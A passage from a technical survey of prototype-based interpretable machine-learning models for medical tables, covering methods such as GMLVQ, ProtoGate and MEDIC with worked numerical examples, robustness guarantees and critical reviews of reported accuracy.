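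Schulz and colleagues compute a range for each column instead. Among all equivalent models, they keep those with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients and report the lowest and highest coefficient each column can have. Each creatinine column would get a range from 0 to 1, which shows that it is useful but the other could replace it. A column with a lower limit well above 0 has no such substitute. Because real columns are seldom exact copies, Schulz and colleagues recommend treating models as equivalent if they agree approximately. The width of the ranges then depends partly on the tolerance the builder sets.

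One of their test tables contains 32 steroid markers for 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumours. Correlation is probably a problem there, since the body makes many steroids from one another. Diagnosing these tumours is also the best-known medical use of the method. Biehl and colleagues applied GMLVQ to it in a 2012 paper cited in *Metric Learning in Dimensionality Reduction*. *Admire LVQ*, which comes from the research project that developed much of the method, describes tumour classification as a particularly successful application. GMLVQ may well have classified these tumours accurately, but a doctor using its matrix to learn which steroids matter would still need the ranges.

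### Prototypes with room for normal variation

A single point is a crude description of a class. Healthy people differ in age, and a model with one healthy prototype aged 45 treats every year away from 45 as evidence against health. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) compares GLVQ with a version that uses the tangent distance. Each prototype in this version is a point plus a few directions in which a record can move without changing its distance from the prototype. That distance is measured to the nearest position that can be reached from the prototype's point along those directions. Training learns the directions using the same loss as before.

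Suppose the healthy prototype has one such direction, along which creatinine rises by 0.05 mg/dL for every 15 years of age. The point on that line nearest to the 60-year-old patient represents a person of about 60 with a creatinine of 0.95 mg/dL. The squared distance falls from 1.04 to 0.01. A clinician could find this comparison more useful than the original, because it shows how the model represents a healthy person of the patient's age.

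However, the line has no ends, so it also passes through ages of 150 and negative ages. A model with several free directions may match a patient to a combination of values that no person has. The builder can check for this by looking for impossible values in the points matched to real records.

In the 2019 comparison on images of handwritten digits, one prototype per class gave 83% accuracy with plain GLVQ and 95% with the tangent distance and 12 directions. Handwriting varies smoothly, for example in slant and thickness, so the gain on tabular data might be smaller.

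### How far a record can change before its class does

Laboratory results are never exact, so a reviewer may want to know whether a small error could have changed the prediction. For nearest-prototype models, she can calculate a guarantee from the two unsquared distances. For the healthy patient, these are 1.02 to the healthy prototype and 4.00 to the kidney-disease prototype.

Suppose the patient's true values differ from the recorded ones by a change of length r in scaled units. By the triangle inequality, this changes the distance to any prototype by at most r. The new distance is then at most 1.02 + r to the healthy prototype and at least 4.00 − r to the kidney-disease prototype. The class stays the same as long as 1.02 + r is less than 4.00 − r, so no change shorter than (4.00 − 1.02)/2 = 1.49 can alter it. The argument also holds with more prototypes, because every other prototype of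 a wrong class is at least as far away as the nearest one.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved this for a broad family of distances, including the tangent distance, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*. They also showed that the same limit applies when the prototypes move, so if retraining or rounding shifts each prototype by less than 1.49, this patient keeps the same class.

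Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, found that the robustness proof needs only the triangle inequality. Squared distances violate it, so using them here would give a false guarantee of 7.49. Leaving missing columns out of the distance can also violate it, because a record with no values would be at distance zero from every other record.

The guarantee is cautious. For straight-line distance and two prototypes, Voráček and Hein give the exact distance to the border as the difference of the squared distances divided by twice the distance between the prototypes. Here that distance is 14.98/(2 × 4.35) = 1.72. If only creatinine changes, the guarantee covers any value up to about 1.74 mg/dL, but the class does not change until 1.89. If only age changes, the patient would have to be 159 for the class to change.

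A reviewer can conclude that ordinary laboratory error will not flip this prediction, and she can sort patients by their guarantee to find the fragile cases. The prediction may still be wrong, because a healthy prototype in the wrong place gives wrong answers with large guarantees. A large guarantee also doesn't show that the patient resembles anyone in the training data. In this model, the guarantee can reach at most half the distance between the prototypes, 2.18, and a record gets that maximum if it lies far beyond the healthy prototype on the side away from the kidney-disease one, even if no such patient could exist.

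In GMLVQ, the guarantee holds for distances measured with the learned matrix, which can stretch a small change in the original columns into a large one. The 2019 comparison by Saralajew and colleagues illustrates this with attacks that search for the smallest harmful change to an image. GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class classified 95% of the original digits correctly, and 68% when attacks could make changes of length up to 1.5. For GMLVQ with 49 prototypes per class, the same attacks reduced accuracy from 93% to 3%. A clinic would see a much smaller drop, because laboratory errors are not chosen to do harm. Even so, a builder who uses GMLVQ should convert its guarantees back into the units of each column before showing them to anyone.

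### ProtoPal, a system for health checkups

In *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare*, Rana, Shaker and colleagues (2026) applied the tangent-distance version to a large medical table. Their system, ProtoPal, uses the first health checkups of 92,174 people who visited Kurashiki Central Hospital in Japan between 2012 and 2022. The columns include laboratory values, medical history, medication and answers about habits such as smoking and exercise. ProtoPal learns healthy and diseased prototypes for each of 17 diseases.

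To turn distances into a risk score, it draws the smallest sphere around the person that contains prototypes of both classes. Each prototype inside has a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the person, and the risk is the diseased prototypes' share of the total weight. For the patient in the kidney example, the two prototypes give a risk of (1/4.00)/(1/1.02 + 1/4.00), or 20%. A second healthy prototype at a distance of 2.00 would lower it to 14%, although nothing about the patient has changed. With squared distances and only the original two prototypes, the risk would be 6%, which equals (1 + μ)/2. Like the 99.4% in the diabetes example, these percentages may not match how often such patients fall ill.

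Rana and colleagues compared the ranking with that of a Cox model, a standard statistical method that estimates how much each column raises or lowers the rate of a disease. ProtoPal had the higher AUC for 12 of the 17 diseases. The table shows its five losses and its four largest gains, on the same 0-to-100 scale as in the previous section.

| Disease | Cox model | ProtoPal |
|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 83.0 | 71.0 |
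| Cardiomyopathy | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 80.7 | 75.1 |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Other inflammatory liver diseases | 62.9 | 70.9 |
| Angina pectoris | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Fibrosis and cirrhosis of the liver | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| Heart failure | 73.8 | 78.6 |

The average AUC over all 17 diseases is 78.8 for ProtoPal and 77.6 for the Cox model, so the count of 12 wins overstates ProtoPal's advantage. Rana and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not say how they separated training records from test records. Some differences are small enough to be chance, such as the 0.6 points for hypertension. They also did not compare ProtoPal with gradient-boosted trees, which would have been a harder test. The results suggest that readable prototypes can roughly match a standard medical model on this kind of table, but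 an outside team would have to confirm it.

The readable columns helped explain errors. For type 2 diabetes, Rana and colleagues plotted misclassified people beside the prototypes. People with diabetes whom the model had classified as healthy had levels of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, similar to those of the healthy prototypes. A doctor can understand such an error at once and may know which further test would have caught it.

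To give advice, ProtoPal finds the healthy prototype closest to the person and copies that prototype's habits into the person's record. A small neural network, trained on the people around that prototype, then fills in the laboratory values that would go with those habits, and the system recomputes the risk score. In one example with an artificial person, the diabetes score falls from 91.4% to 47.0%. Interviews with doctors, psychologists and patients had suggested that people resist changing everything at once, so ProtoPal's planner orders the changes by picking, at each step, the habit that lowers the score most.

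This advice assumes that the habits cause the difference in risk, which the model has not established. Under an ordinary squared distance, the score can fall just because the edited record looks more like the healthy prototype. Suppose a person has a squared distance of 2 to both the healthy and the diseased prototype, and exercise contributes 1 to the healthy distance and nothing to the diseased one. Copying the healthy prototype's exercise level changes the distances to 1 and 3, which lowers the score from 50% to 25% whether or not exercise affects the disease.

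The training data cannot show whether people who change a habit improve as much as ProtoPal predicts, because they include only one visit per person. People whose doctors have warned them may already drink less than healthy people do, which could lead the model to associate drinking less with disease. Many participants came back for later checkups, and Rana and colleagues could use those visits to test the predictions, although only a trial that assigned the advice at random could rule out other explanations.

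The paper presents ProtoPal as a demonstration. Most of its authors work for NEC companies, and the system runs on enlAIght, NEC's library for prototype models. The authors expect that seeing an "ideal healthy self" will motivate people, but have not yet tested this.

### Accuracy on complex data and long rows

These models seem to lose little accuracy on small tables of ordinary measurements. On the Pima records, GMLVQ has an error of 23.4%, which is within the 19.3% to 27.2% range that Schneider and colleagues quote for support vector machines, a strong conventional method, though the studies behind that range may have split the data differently.

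The loss in accuracy is larger on complex data. In their 2024 work on robust prototype networks, Saralajew and colleagues measured 80.5% accuracy on digit images for GLVQ with two prototypes per class, compared with 92.2% for a network with the same number of reference points but a freely weighted head. More prototypes narrow the gap. GLVQ reaches 95% with 128 per class, but for ten digits that makes 1,280 prototypes, more than anyone approving a model would read.

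Long rows cause a similar problem even with few prototypes, because each prototype needs a value in every column. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that one prototype per class for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many categories, would take 150 million numbers, compared with 26 million for a common deep network. A table with 500 columns is much smaller, but GMLVQ still needs a matrix as large as the one in the Mahalanobis distance. A builder can restrict Ω to two rows, which leaves 1,000 coefficients and lets a reviewer see every patient as a point on a two-dimensional plot. However, each axis mixes up to 500 columns, so she can see which patients are close together but can no longer tell why.

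## Learning prototypes inside a neural network

ProtoGate and MEDIC use neural networks to shorten the comparison between long rows. ProtoGate selects a few columns for each record, and MEDIC breaks each record into parts that cover a few value ranges each.

### ProtoGate: a vote on selected columns

Jiang and colleagues tested ProtoGate mainly on seven biomedical tables with 62 to 197 records and 2,000 to 5,966 columns. ProtoGate's gating network computes a mask for each record, with one number between 0 and 1 for each column. Multiplying the record by its mask sets the unselected columns to 0. ProtoGate then finds the K masked training records closest to the new masked record in straight-line distance, and predicts the class most of them belong to.

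The gating network selects columns in two steps. All records share the weights of its first layer, and training penalises the absolute size of those weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A column drops out for every record when all the weights leading from it are zero. The later layers compute a separate mask for each record. They produce a value for every column, so they can bring back one that the first layer dropped. A second penalty keeps the number of selected columns per record small.

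A column counts as selected even if its mask value is only 0.1. It then enters the comparison at a tenth of its real value, so a reviewer needs to see the mask values as well as the names of the selected columns.

For each training record, ProtoGate reduces the two penalties plus the loss

K − (p₁ + … + pₖ)

where the sum has K terms and each term is the probability that the first, second or later neighbour has the record's own class. The loss is therefore the expected number of neighbours from a wrong class. With three neighbours and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, it is 0.9. Ordinary sorting gives training nothing to work with, because a small change in a distance usually leaves the order of the neighbours as it was. ProtoGate therefore trains with a soft form of sorting, which assigns each record a probability of being the nth nearest, and switches to ordinary sorting for predictions.

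The vote has no trainable weights. Jiang and colleagues left them out to avoid co-adaptation, in which a selector and a predictor that train together reach high accuracy with uninformative columns. They cite L2X, an earlier selection method that classified 96% of handwritten digits correctly from a single pixel each. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, but the selector can pick a different pixel for each digit. The predictor then learns which digit each position stands for, which it could not do without trainable weights.

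### What masking does to distances

Masking can separate similar patients and merge dissimilar ones. In this invented example with two standardised columns, the first pair have different masks and the second pair have the same mask.

| | Original values | Masked values | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical patients | (2.0, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.0) | (2.0, 0) and (0, 2.0) | 0.14 | 2.83 |
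| Very different patients | (2.0, 5.0) and (2.0, −5.0) | (2.0, 0) and (2.0, 0) | 10.00 | 0.00 |

In a standardised column, 0 is the average value. The first patient therefore enters the vote with an average value in the second column, although her real value is 2.1 standard deviations above average.

If the second column is noise, the builder wants the distance of zero in the second row, because irrelevant columns make distances in wide tables uninformative. But if the gating network wrongly drops creatinine, a patient in kidney failure can match a healthy patient perfectly, and a clinician who sees only the selected columns can't notice the error.

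The first row shows a gap in the defence against co-adaptation. Suppose the gating network keeps the first column for every patient it classifies as healthy and the second column for every patient it classifies as ill. Healthy patients then land near (2, 0) and ill patients near (0, 2), and the vote is always right. But the gating network has done the classifying, and the displayed neighbours match the patient mainly because they have the same mask.

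Jiang and colleagues tested for co-adaptation on three artificial tables of 200 records and 100 columns, where they knew which columns mattered. They ranked ten methods by accuracy and again by how well they found the right columns. ProtoGate ranked at least as high for finding columns as for accuracy on all three tables, whereas the rival method LSPIN ranked first for accuracy on one table but sixth for finding columns. This makes a code like the one above unlikely on those tables, but a builder should still check real data by comparing the masks of nearly identical records. The builder could also apply the new patient's mask to every training record, so that each comparison uses the same columns for both records, but this would change the model, so the builder would have to retrain and test it.

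Jiang and colleagues illustrate an explained prediction with a two-dimensional map of patients from a colon cancer table, marking the three training patients nearest to a new patient as evidence. A clinician would learn more from a small table showing the selected columns, the values for the new patient and the three neighbours, and the four masks.

### How accurate ProtoGate is

The table compares ProtoGate with a plain neural network, Lasso (a linear model that drops columns), and whichever of the 16 rival methods did best. The scores are balanced accuracies in percent, so each class counts equally however many patients it has. The table names are those Jiang and colleagues use.

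| | ProtoGate | Plain network | Lasso | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colon | 83.95 | 80.00 | 79.40 | 81.30 |
| lung | 93.44 | 96.47 | 94.47 | 96.47 |
| meta-dr | 60.43 | 57.89 | 58.58 | 60.01 |
| meta-pam | 95.96 | 96.17 | 95.15 | 97.18 |
| prostate | 90.58 | 87.22 | 91.18 | 91.38 |
| tcga-2y | 61.18 | 60.18 | 56.99 | 60.18 |
| toxicity | 92.34 | 94.48 | 91.86 | 94.48 |

ProtoGate ranked first on three of the seven tables and never below third. Its average rank of 2.00 was the best, compared with 3.86 for the plain network. Its average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 82.6% compared with 81.8% for the plain network and 81.1% for Lasso. ProtoGate's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 to 10 points across the 25 train-and-test splits of each table. When a table has 62 patients, each of the five test groups holds 12 or 13, so one changed prediction moves ordinary accuracy by about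 8 points.

Jiang and colleagues chose each method's settings from validation results pooled over all 25 splits. A patient in the test group of one split could be in the validation group of another, so the settings were not fully independent of the test patients. All the methods had this advantage, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Column selection seems to matter. A plain nearest-neighbour vote on all columns stayed below 72% accuracy on the colon table, 12 points behind ProtoGate. On the toxicity table, ProtoGate's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 70.3% without the penalty on each record's mask, and to 87.4% without the penalty on the shared first layer. For tables this wide, ProtoGate looks about as accurate as good conventional methods, so a builder could reasonably choose it for the neighbours it provides. Jiang and colleagues also report competitive accuracy on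 four tables with 846 to 2,000 records, although they designed ProtoGate for smaller ones.

### MEDIC: comparing parts of a record

ProtoGate's prototypes are patient records with most columns blanked out. MEDIC, by Karolczak and Stefanowski, instead stores combinations of value ranges that can each match many patients.

It begins by sorting each numeric column into bins, typically three, for low, medium and high values. A hard boundary would block training, because moving it slightly changes nothing for most patients. During the first stage of training, each value therefore belongs partly to several bins. If bin k has its centre at μₖ, a value x belongs to it to the degree

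exp(−(x − μₖ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(x − μⱼ)²/2σ²)

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. The sum runs over all the bins of the column, and σ sets how much the bins blur into each other. Training adjusts the centres and σ along with the rest of the network. Later, each value goes entirely to the bin with the nearest centre. The following example uses invented centres for glucose at 5.0, 6.5 and 9.0 mmol/L and a σ of 0.5.

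| Glucose | Low | Medium | High | Final bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 57% | 43% | 0% | low |
| 5.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | medium |
| 6.3 | 4% | 96% | 0% | medium |

The final boundaries lie halfway between the centres, at 5.75 and 7.75, so MEDIC treats 5.8 and 7.7 as the same value but 5.7 and 5.8 as different ones.

After binning, a record is a long list of zeros and ones, with a one for each bin or category that applies. MEDIC multiplies this list by several masks, each of which keeps only a few entries to produce one part of the record. MEDIC uses the same masks for all patients, whereas ProtoGate computes a new mask for each patient. A small neural network turns each part into an embedding, a vector of 2 to 16 numbers, and MEDIC measures the distance from each embedding to each prototype. With three parts and two prototypes, the distances for one patient might look like this (invented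 numbers):

| | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part a | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Part b | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Part c | 2.2 | 1.1 |

MEDIC keeps the smallest distance in each column, here 0.3 and 0.9. A linear classification head multiplies these distances by learned weights, adds up the products for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

MEDIC compares a prototype with every part of the patient's record and picks the closest, so the best match may cover different columns from the prototype. A prototype about liver enzymes could match the part about platelets and copper if the small network gives them similar embeddings. A reviewer should therefore see the matching part of the patient's record beside the prototype.

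### Training MEDIC

MEDIC trains in three stages. First, it trains the whole network with soft bins and prototypes that start at random positions. It then makes the bins hard, rounds every mask entry to 0 or 1, and retrains the remaining layers. Finally, it replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real training record, so that a reviewer can read it, and retrains only the head.

The loss has three terms:

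classification error + λ₁ · (average size of the mask entries) − λ₂ · (average distance between prototypes)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are settings that the builder chooses. The second term makes parts shorter by pushing mask entries to zero. The third lowers the loss as prototypes move farther apart, which should make them different from each other. However, the distance between embeddings only roughly measures how much their content differs. Doubling all the embeddings and prototypes and shrinking the head's weights to match would lower the loss without changing any prediction.

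Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend starting with a high λ₁ and no reward for distance. They suggest lowering λ₁ until the parts have a comprehensible length, ideally fewer than five to seven features, before raising λ₂. The builder therefore sets part of the model's readability by hand.

On a table of patients with cirrhosis, MEDIC could learn up to 52 prototypes, and after the third stage it had 14 different ones. It had 10 out of a possible 40 for kidney disease, and 8 out of 44 for diabetes. The MEDIC paper takes the repeated prototypes as a sign that the model stops when it runs out of informative patterns. A short list helps the reviewer, but the head gives each copy of a prototype its own weight, so the reviewer needs the total for all the copies to know how much that prototype counts. The published list of 14 cirrhosis prototypes also includes one of them twice.

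The shortest part on that list requires bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43 mg/dL, no enlarged liver and no spider-like blood vessels on the skin. The longest has nine conditions, more than Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend.

The paper also reports that the learned boundaries often match clinical thresholds. Albumin's boundary of 3.70 g/dL is fairly close to the clinical lower limit of 3.5. The match is poor for prothrombin time, which measures how fast blood clots. Its two boundaries, 10.52 and 10.93 seconds, both lie inside the normal range of 10 to 13 seconds, so a normal result of 12 falls in the same bin as a dangerous result of 20. Copper has only two usable bins, because its lowest bin ends at −8.98 and no patient can have a negative copper level. These boundaries may suit the training data, but a clinician who reads "high prothrombin time" in a part would probably misunderstand it.

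### How accurate MEDIC is

Karolczak and Stefanowski measure accuracy with the g-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model labels ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it labels healthy. A model that labels everyone healthy scores 0, even if most patients are healthy.

| | Cirrhosis | Kidney disease | Diabetes |
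|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 312 | 158 | 768 |
| Decision tree | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 0.674 | 1.000 | 0.743 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.745 |
| Plain neural network | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| MEDIC | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

MEDIC leads on cirrhosis by 0.005, ties with two other methods on kidney disease and comes fourth of five on diabetes. None of these differences is strong evidence that one method is better than another. A simple percentage near 69%, estimated from 312 patients, has a standard error of 2.6 points, five times MEDIC's lead on cirrhosis. One of the three outcomes in the cirrhosis dataset also has only 19 patients, or about four in each test group. The kidney disease dataset is too easy to classify to show which method is better. Misclassifying a single patient from its smaller class would account for roughly the whole gap between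 0.989 and 1.000.

How Karolczak and Stefanowski chose the settings adds more doubt. For each method, they ran 100 trials with different settings to maximise the g-mean under five-fold cross-validation, and they don't describe using a separate group of patients for the final score. If the table shows the winning trials' scores, luck has raised all of them, possibly more for some methods than for others.

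One column in the cirrhosis table may also leak the outcome. It counts the days since a patient registered, and it appears in several prototype parts. If the count stops when a patient dies, a short count partly reveals the outcome, and no doctor would have that number at the time of prediction. This would inflate every method's score and make the parts that include the column useless in a clinic.

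I think that MEDIC loses little accuracy on small medical tables, and that the claim that it is sometimes more accurate has no support yet. The same two researchers, Karolczak and Stefanowski, are cautious in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, where they write that extracting prototype parts, which is common for images, "has not yet been successfully implemented in tabular data".

### Networks that use prototypes for something else

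Some networks for tabular data have prototypes that aren't meant for reviewers to read. *PTaRL* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2024), for example, aims to make existing networks more accurate. Ye, Fan and colleagues observed that networks for tabular data tend to mix the classes together in latent space, and that adding layers doesn't help.

PTaRL first trains an ordinary network, groups its latent vectors into clusters, and uses the cluster centres as the starting prototypes. The number of prototypes grows with the logarithm of the number of columns, so there are very few. For 500 columns there would be seven, using the natural logarithm rounded up. PTaRL then restarts the network and adds a small second network, which assigns each record one coordinate per prototype. The head receives the sum of the prototypes, each multiplied by its coordinate, instead of the record's own latent vector. For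 example, a record with coordinates of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes 0.7 times the first prototype plus 0.3 times the second.

One extra loss term pulls each record's latent vector and its prototypes together, another gives records of the same class similar coordinates, and a third makes the prototypes orthogonal to each other. Orthogonality lets the prototypes represent records efficiently, but it also moves them away from the cluster centres where they started. A trained prototype is a direction in latent space and may not lie near any patient's latent vector.

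Ye and colleagues added PTaRL to six networks and tested each on six tables. PTaRL improved all 36 results. On Adult, a census table for predicting who earns more than $50,000, it raised a plain network's accuracy from 82.5% to 86.8%, and the best networks reached 87.1% with it. The 82.5% baseline looks low, though. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured 85.0% on Adult for a plain network and 86.9% for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. The two papers split the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that PTaRL brings a weakly tuned network up to the level of boosted trees.

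Elhadri and colleagues' own network, XNNTab, is closer to what a reviewer needs, although it stores no cases. It breaks a network's latent vectors into 64 components and adds up their weighted values to reach a prediction. A separate program then describes each component with a rule. One rule picks out people who are not married, are 37 or younger and have an education code below 12. On Adult, about 30 components are active for an average person, so explaining one prediction takes about 30 rules. Each rule is also approximate. The one above covers 61% of the people who strongly activate its component. In MEDIC, by contrast, the value ranges are the network's actual input.

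A prototype can also be a single value in a single column. *ProtoNAM* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2024) uses such values to improve additive models, which fit one curve per column and add the curves' heights to make a prediction. Neural networks tend to fit smooth curves, which can miss sudden jumps in real effects, for example at retirement age. ProtoNAM places several prototype values along each column and fits a straight line around each. For each record, it averages these lines, giving more weight to those whose prototypes are closer to the record's value. Further network layers then turn the average into the height of the curve.

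The weights follow the same formula as MEDIC's soft bins and harden similarly as σ shrinks during training. Suppose ages 60 and 70 are prototypes with flat lines at 0.2 and 0.8 (invented numbers). At age 64, the average is 0.44 with a σ of 5 years and 0.20 with a σ of 1 year. As σ approaches zero, the average jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at age 65, so the later layers can produce a curve that jumps there.

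On two intensive-care datasets, ProtoNAM reached AUC values of 83.4 and 81.4, against 83.5 and 80.9 for the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model built from trees. ProtoNAM gives a reviewer curves that show exactly what each column contributes to the prediction. Despite the word "prototype" in its name, it does not show the reviewer similar patients.

### A foundation model that behaves like a prototype classifier

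Tabular foundation models are large networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new table's labelled and unlabelled records together as input and predict the missing labels without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of three such models.

Prototypes can be computed from TabICLv2, although it was not designed to use them, by averaging the latent vectors from its last layer within each class. Each new record then gets the class of the nearest average. This rule was 85.4% accurate over 49 tables, compared with 86.4% for the model itself, and it met the study's standard for a faithful description on 43 of the tables.

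The finding does not extend to every foundation model. On TabPFNv2, which is about as accurate, the same rule reached only 52.3%. A weighted vote among the labelled records, with weights taken from one of the later layers, described that model much better, at 80.4%. The nearest-average rule also failed when TabICLv2 had to predict a number instead of a class. Biloš and colleagues add that their rules describe the models' inputs and outputs, not the internal computation.

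A class average in the last layer is of little use to a reviewer, because its entries do not correspond to the table's columns and it blends every labelled patient in the class. Their vote among the five nearest labelled records in the same layer looks more practical, and it was 85.6% accurate, slightly better than the class averages. A clinic could show a doctor those five patients, but they would be a post-hoc explanation, because the model does not use the vote to make its prediction. The clinic would have to check how often the vote matches the model's prediction on its own patients.

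### When a distant prototype outweighs the nearest one

In their 2024 work on robust prototype networks, Saralajew and colleagues raise two objections to calling a deep prototype network interpretable. One is that a distant prototype with a large weight can affect the prediction more than the nearest prototype does, as in the earlier ProtoPNet calculation.

MEDIC's invented distances of 0.3 and 0.9 illustrate this. Many heads convert a distance d into a similarity of e^(−d), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as d grows. Suppose prototype 1 stands for survival and prototype 2 for death, and their learned weights are 1 and 2.

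| | Distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 (survival) | 0.3 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Prototype 2 (death) | 0.9 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.81 |

The model predicts death, although the patient is three times as far from the death prototype as from the survival prototype. A doctor who sees the nearest prototype first would find that it contradicts the prediction. MEDIC's head uses the distances directly, but it can produce the same reversal. With weights of −4 for survival and −1 for death, the scores are −1.2 and −0.9, so death again has the higher score.

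Saralajew and colleagues found a real case in PIPNet, the image network with the uneven weights for jays. A photograph of a fish crow most closely matched a patch of feathers, which correctly indicated a crow. A hooked beak matched less closely but had a larger weight, and PIPNet predicted a raven.

ProtoGate avoids this problem because each of the K neighbours has one vote. A builder who wants learned weights needs a way to limit them.

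### Classification-by-Components

Saralajew and colleagues propose a head that turns the weights into probabilities. It is a revision of Classification-by-Components, a method from 2019, in which a component is a prototype that doesn't belong to any one class. The score of class c is

Σₖ bₖ · [rₖsₖ + (1 − rₖ)(1 − sₖ)]

where sₖ is the record's similarity to component k, between 0 and 1. The other two numbers are specific to the class. The share bₖ says how much component k matters to it, and the shares of a class add up to 1. The requirement rₖ is 1 if the component should be present and 0 if it should be absent, and it can also lie in between.

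Suppose survival has a share of 0.7 on the presence of prototype 1 and 0.3 on the absence of prototype 2, while death has 0.6 on the presence of prototype 2 and 0.4 on the absence of prototype 1. For the patient above, the scores are

survival: 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.70

death: 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.35

Survival now has the highest score. No weight can grow without limit, and a class scores near 1 only if the input provides nearly all the evidence the class requires. The 2019 version divided by the total evidence, so it could reach full confidence with almost no evidence.

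The revised head still doesn't guarantee that the nearest prototype decides. Suppose the survival score gives a weight of 0.4 to prototype 1 and 0.6 to a third prototype at a distance of 4, while the death score depends only on prototype 2. Survival then scores 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.31 and death scores 0.41, so the model predicts death even though prototype 1 is nearest. The head can also learn a different scale for each prototype and divide the distance by it before computing the similarity. If the scale is 0.2 for prototype 1 and 1 for prototype 2, the similarities are 0.22 and 0.41, so the nearer prototype gets the lower similarity. A builder who wants the nearest prototype to decide should use the nearest-prototype rule.

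Counting a prototype's absence as evidence creates another difficulty for the reviewer. A patient who resembles neither prototype has similarities close to 0. With the first set of shares, survival then scores about 0.3 and death about 0.4, so the model predicts death without a similar prototype to support it. These low scores are a warning sign, but the reviewer can see them only if the display includes them.

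Leaving out absence makes the head easier to read but much less accurate. On photographs of birds, replacing PIPNet's head with the new, more constrained one raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.8%, but a version that could use only presence reached 28.6%. On handwritten digits, tested without an encoder, the constraint lowered accuracy from 92.2% with a freely weighted head to 87.4% with the new head, and the presence-only version reached 77.3%. All these results come from images, so a builder would have to measure the effect on accuracy for tables.

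### Closeness that nobody can explain

Saralajew and colleagues also object that nobody can see why an encoder places two records close together. A better head does not address this, and they accept that the objection applies to their own deep model too.

MEDIC reduces the problem by feeding its small network a few readable conditions at a time instead of a whole record. A reviewer knows which conditions went in but can't tell from them how far apart two parts will be, because the network may separate parts that share most of their conditions and bring together parts that share none. In the published cirrhosis example, the patient has an enlarged liver, but the part that MEDIC rates as most similar requires a liver that isn't enlarged.

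In ProtoGate, the opaque step comes earlier, when a neural network produces the masks. A reviewer can't see why it keeps one gene and drops another. Once the masks are fixed, though, the reviewer can check the distance between two patients column by column with a calculator, as in the first diabetes example.

Without an encoder, the Classification-by-Components head can measure similarity in the original features, and Saralajew and colleagues consider that version fully interpretable. On a table, its components would be complete rows, as in GLVQ, although several classes could share them. That might suit a table with ten or twenty columns, but with 500 columns a reviewer would have to read 500 values for every component.

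## Keeping prototypes where the data are

A prototype that averages its class can fall where the class has no records. Suppose six patients in a table have an abnormal level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), with values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.2 mIU/L (these and all later TSH values are invented). A low TSH usually means the thyroid is overactive, and a high TSH usually means it is underactive. Values between about 0.4 and 4 are normal. The average of the six is 3.0, so using the class average as the prototype for "abnormal TSH" would show reviewers a normal value.

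Anyone who knows TSH would spot that error. An unrealistic prototype is harder to spot when each of its values is typical but no patient has the combination. Free T4, a thyroid hormone, usually moves in the opposite direction to TSH. Suppose the abnormal class contains three groups.

| Share of the class | TSH | Free T4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | low | high |
| 30% | high | low |
| 30% | high | normal |

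The most common TSH level in the class is high (60%), and the most common free T4 level is also high (40%). A prototype made from the most common value of each column would therefore have high TSH and high free T4, a combination none of these patients has. Checking each column against its usual range cannot detect this, so the builder has to compare the whole prototype with whole records, for example by measuring its distance to the nearest real record of its class.

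### Why separating the classes is not enough

Training can also move prototypes away from the data, because distant prototypes can still separate the classes correctly. Suppose healthy patients have TSH values around 2 and patients with an underactive thyroid have values around 6. Prototypes at 2 and 6 put the border between the classes at 4. Prototypes at −10 and 18 do too, so the two models classify every patient identically, even though a TSH of −10 is impossible.

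Some losses are lower for the impossible pair of prototypes. In the simplest version of the network by Li and colleagues, each class's score is minus the squared distance to its prototype. For a healthy patient with a TSH of 3, the two scores are −1 and −9 with prototypes at 2 and 6, and −169 and −225 with prototypes at −10 and 18. The gap between the scores grows from 8 to 56, which lowers the classification loss. If nothing else holds the prototypes in place, they can keep moving apart indefinitely.

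GLVQ limits this drift because its relative distance μ divides by the sum of the two squared distances. For the same patient, μ is −0.80 with the near pair and −0.14 with the far pair, so the near pair has the lower cost. But GLVQ trains for classification, and any resemblance between a prototype and its class is a by-product. *Generative versus Discriminative Prototype Based Classification* (Hammer, Nebel and colleagues, 2014) shows, using a few benchmarks, that neither GLVQ nor robust soft LVQ, a probabilistic relative, explicitly optimises for representative prototypes.

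### Terms that pull prototypes and records together

Li and colleagues add two closeness terms to the loss:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

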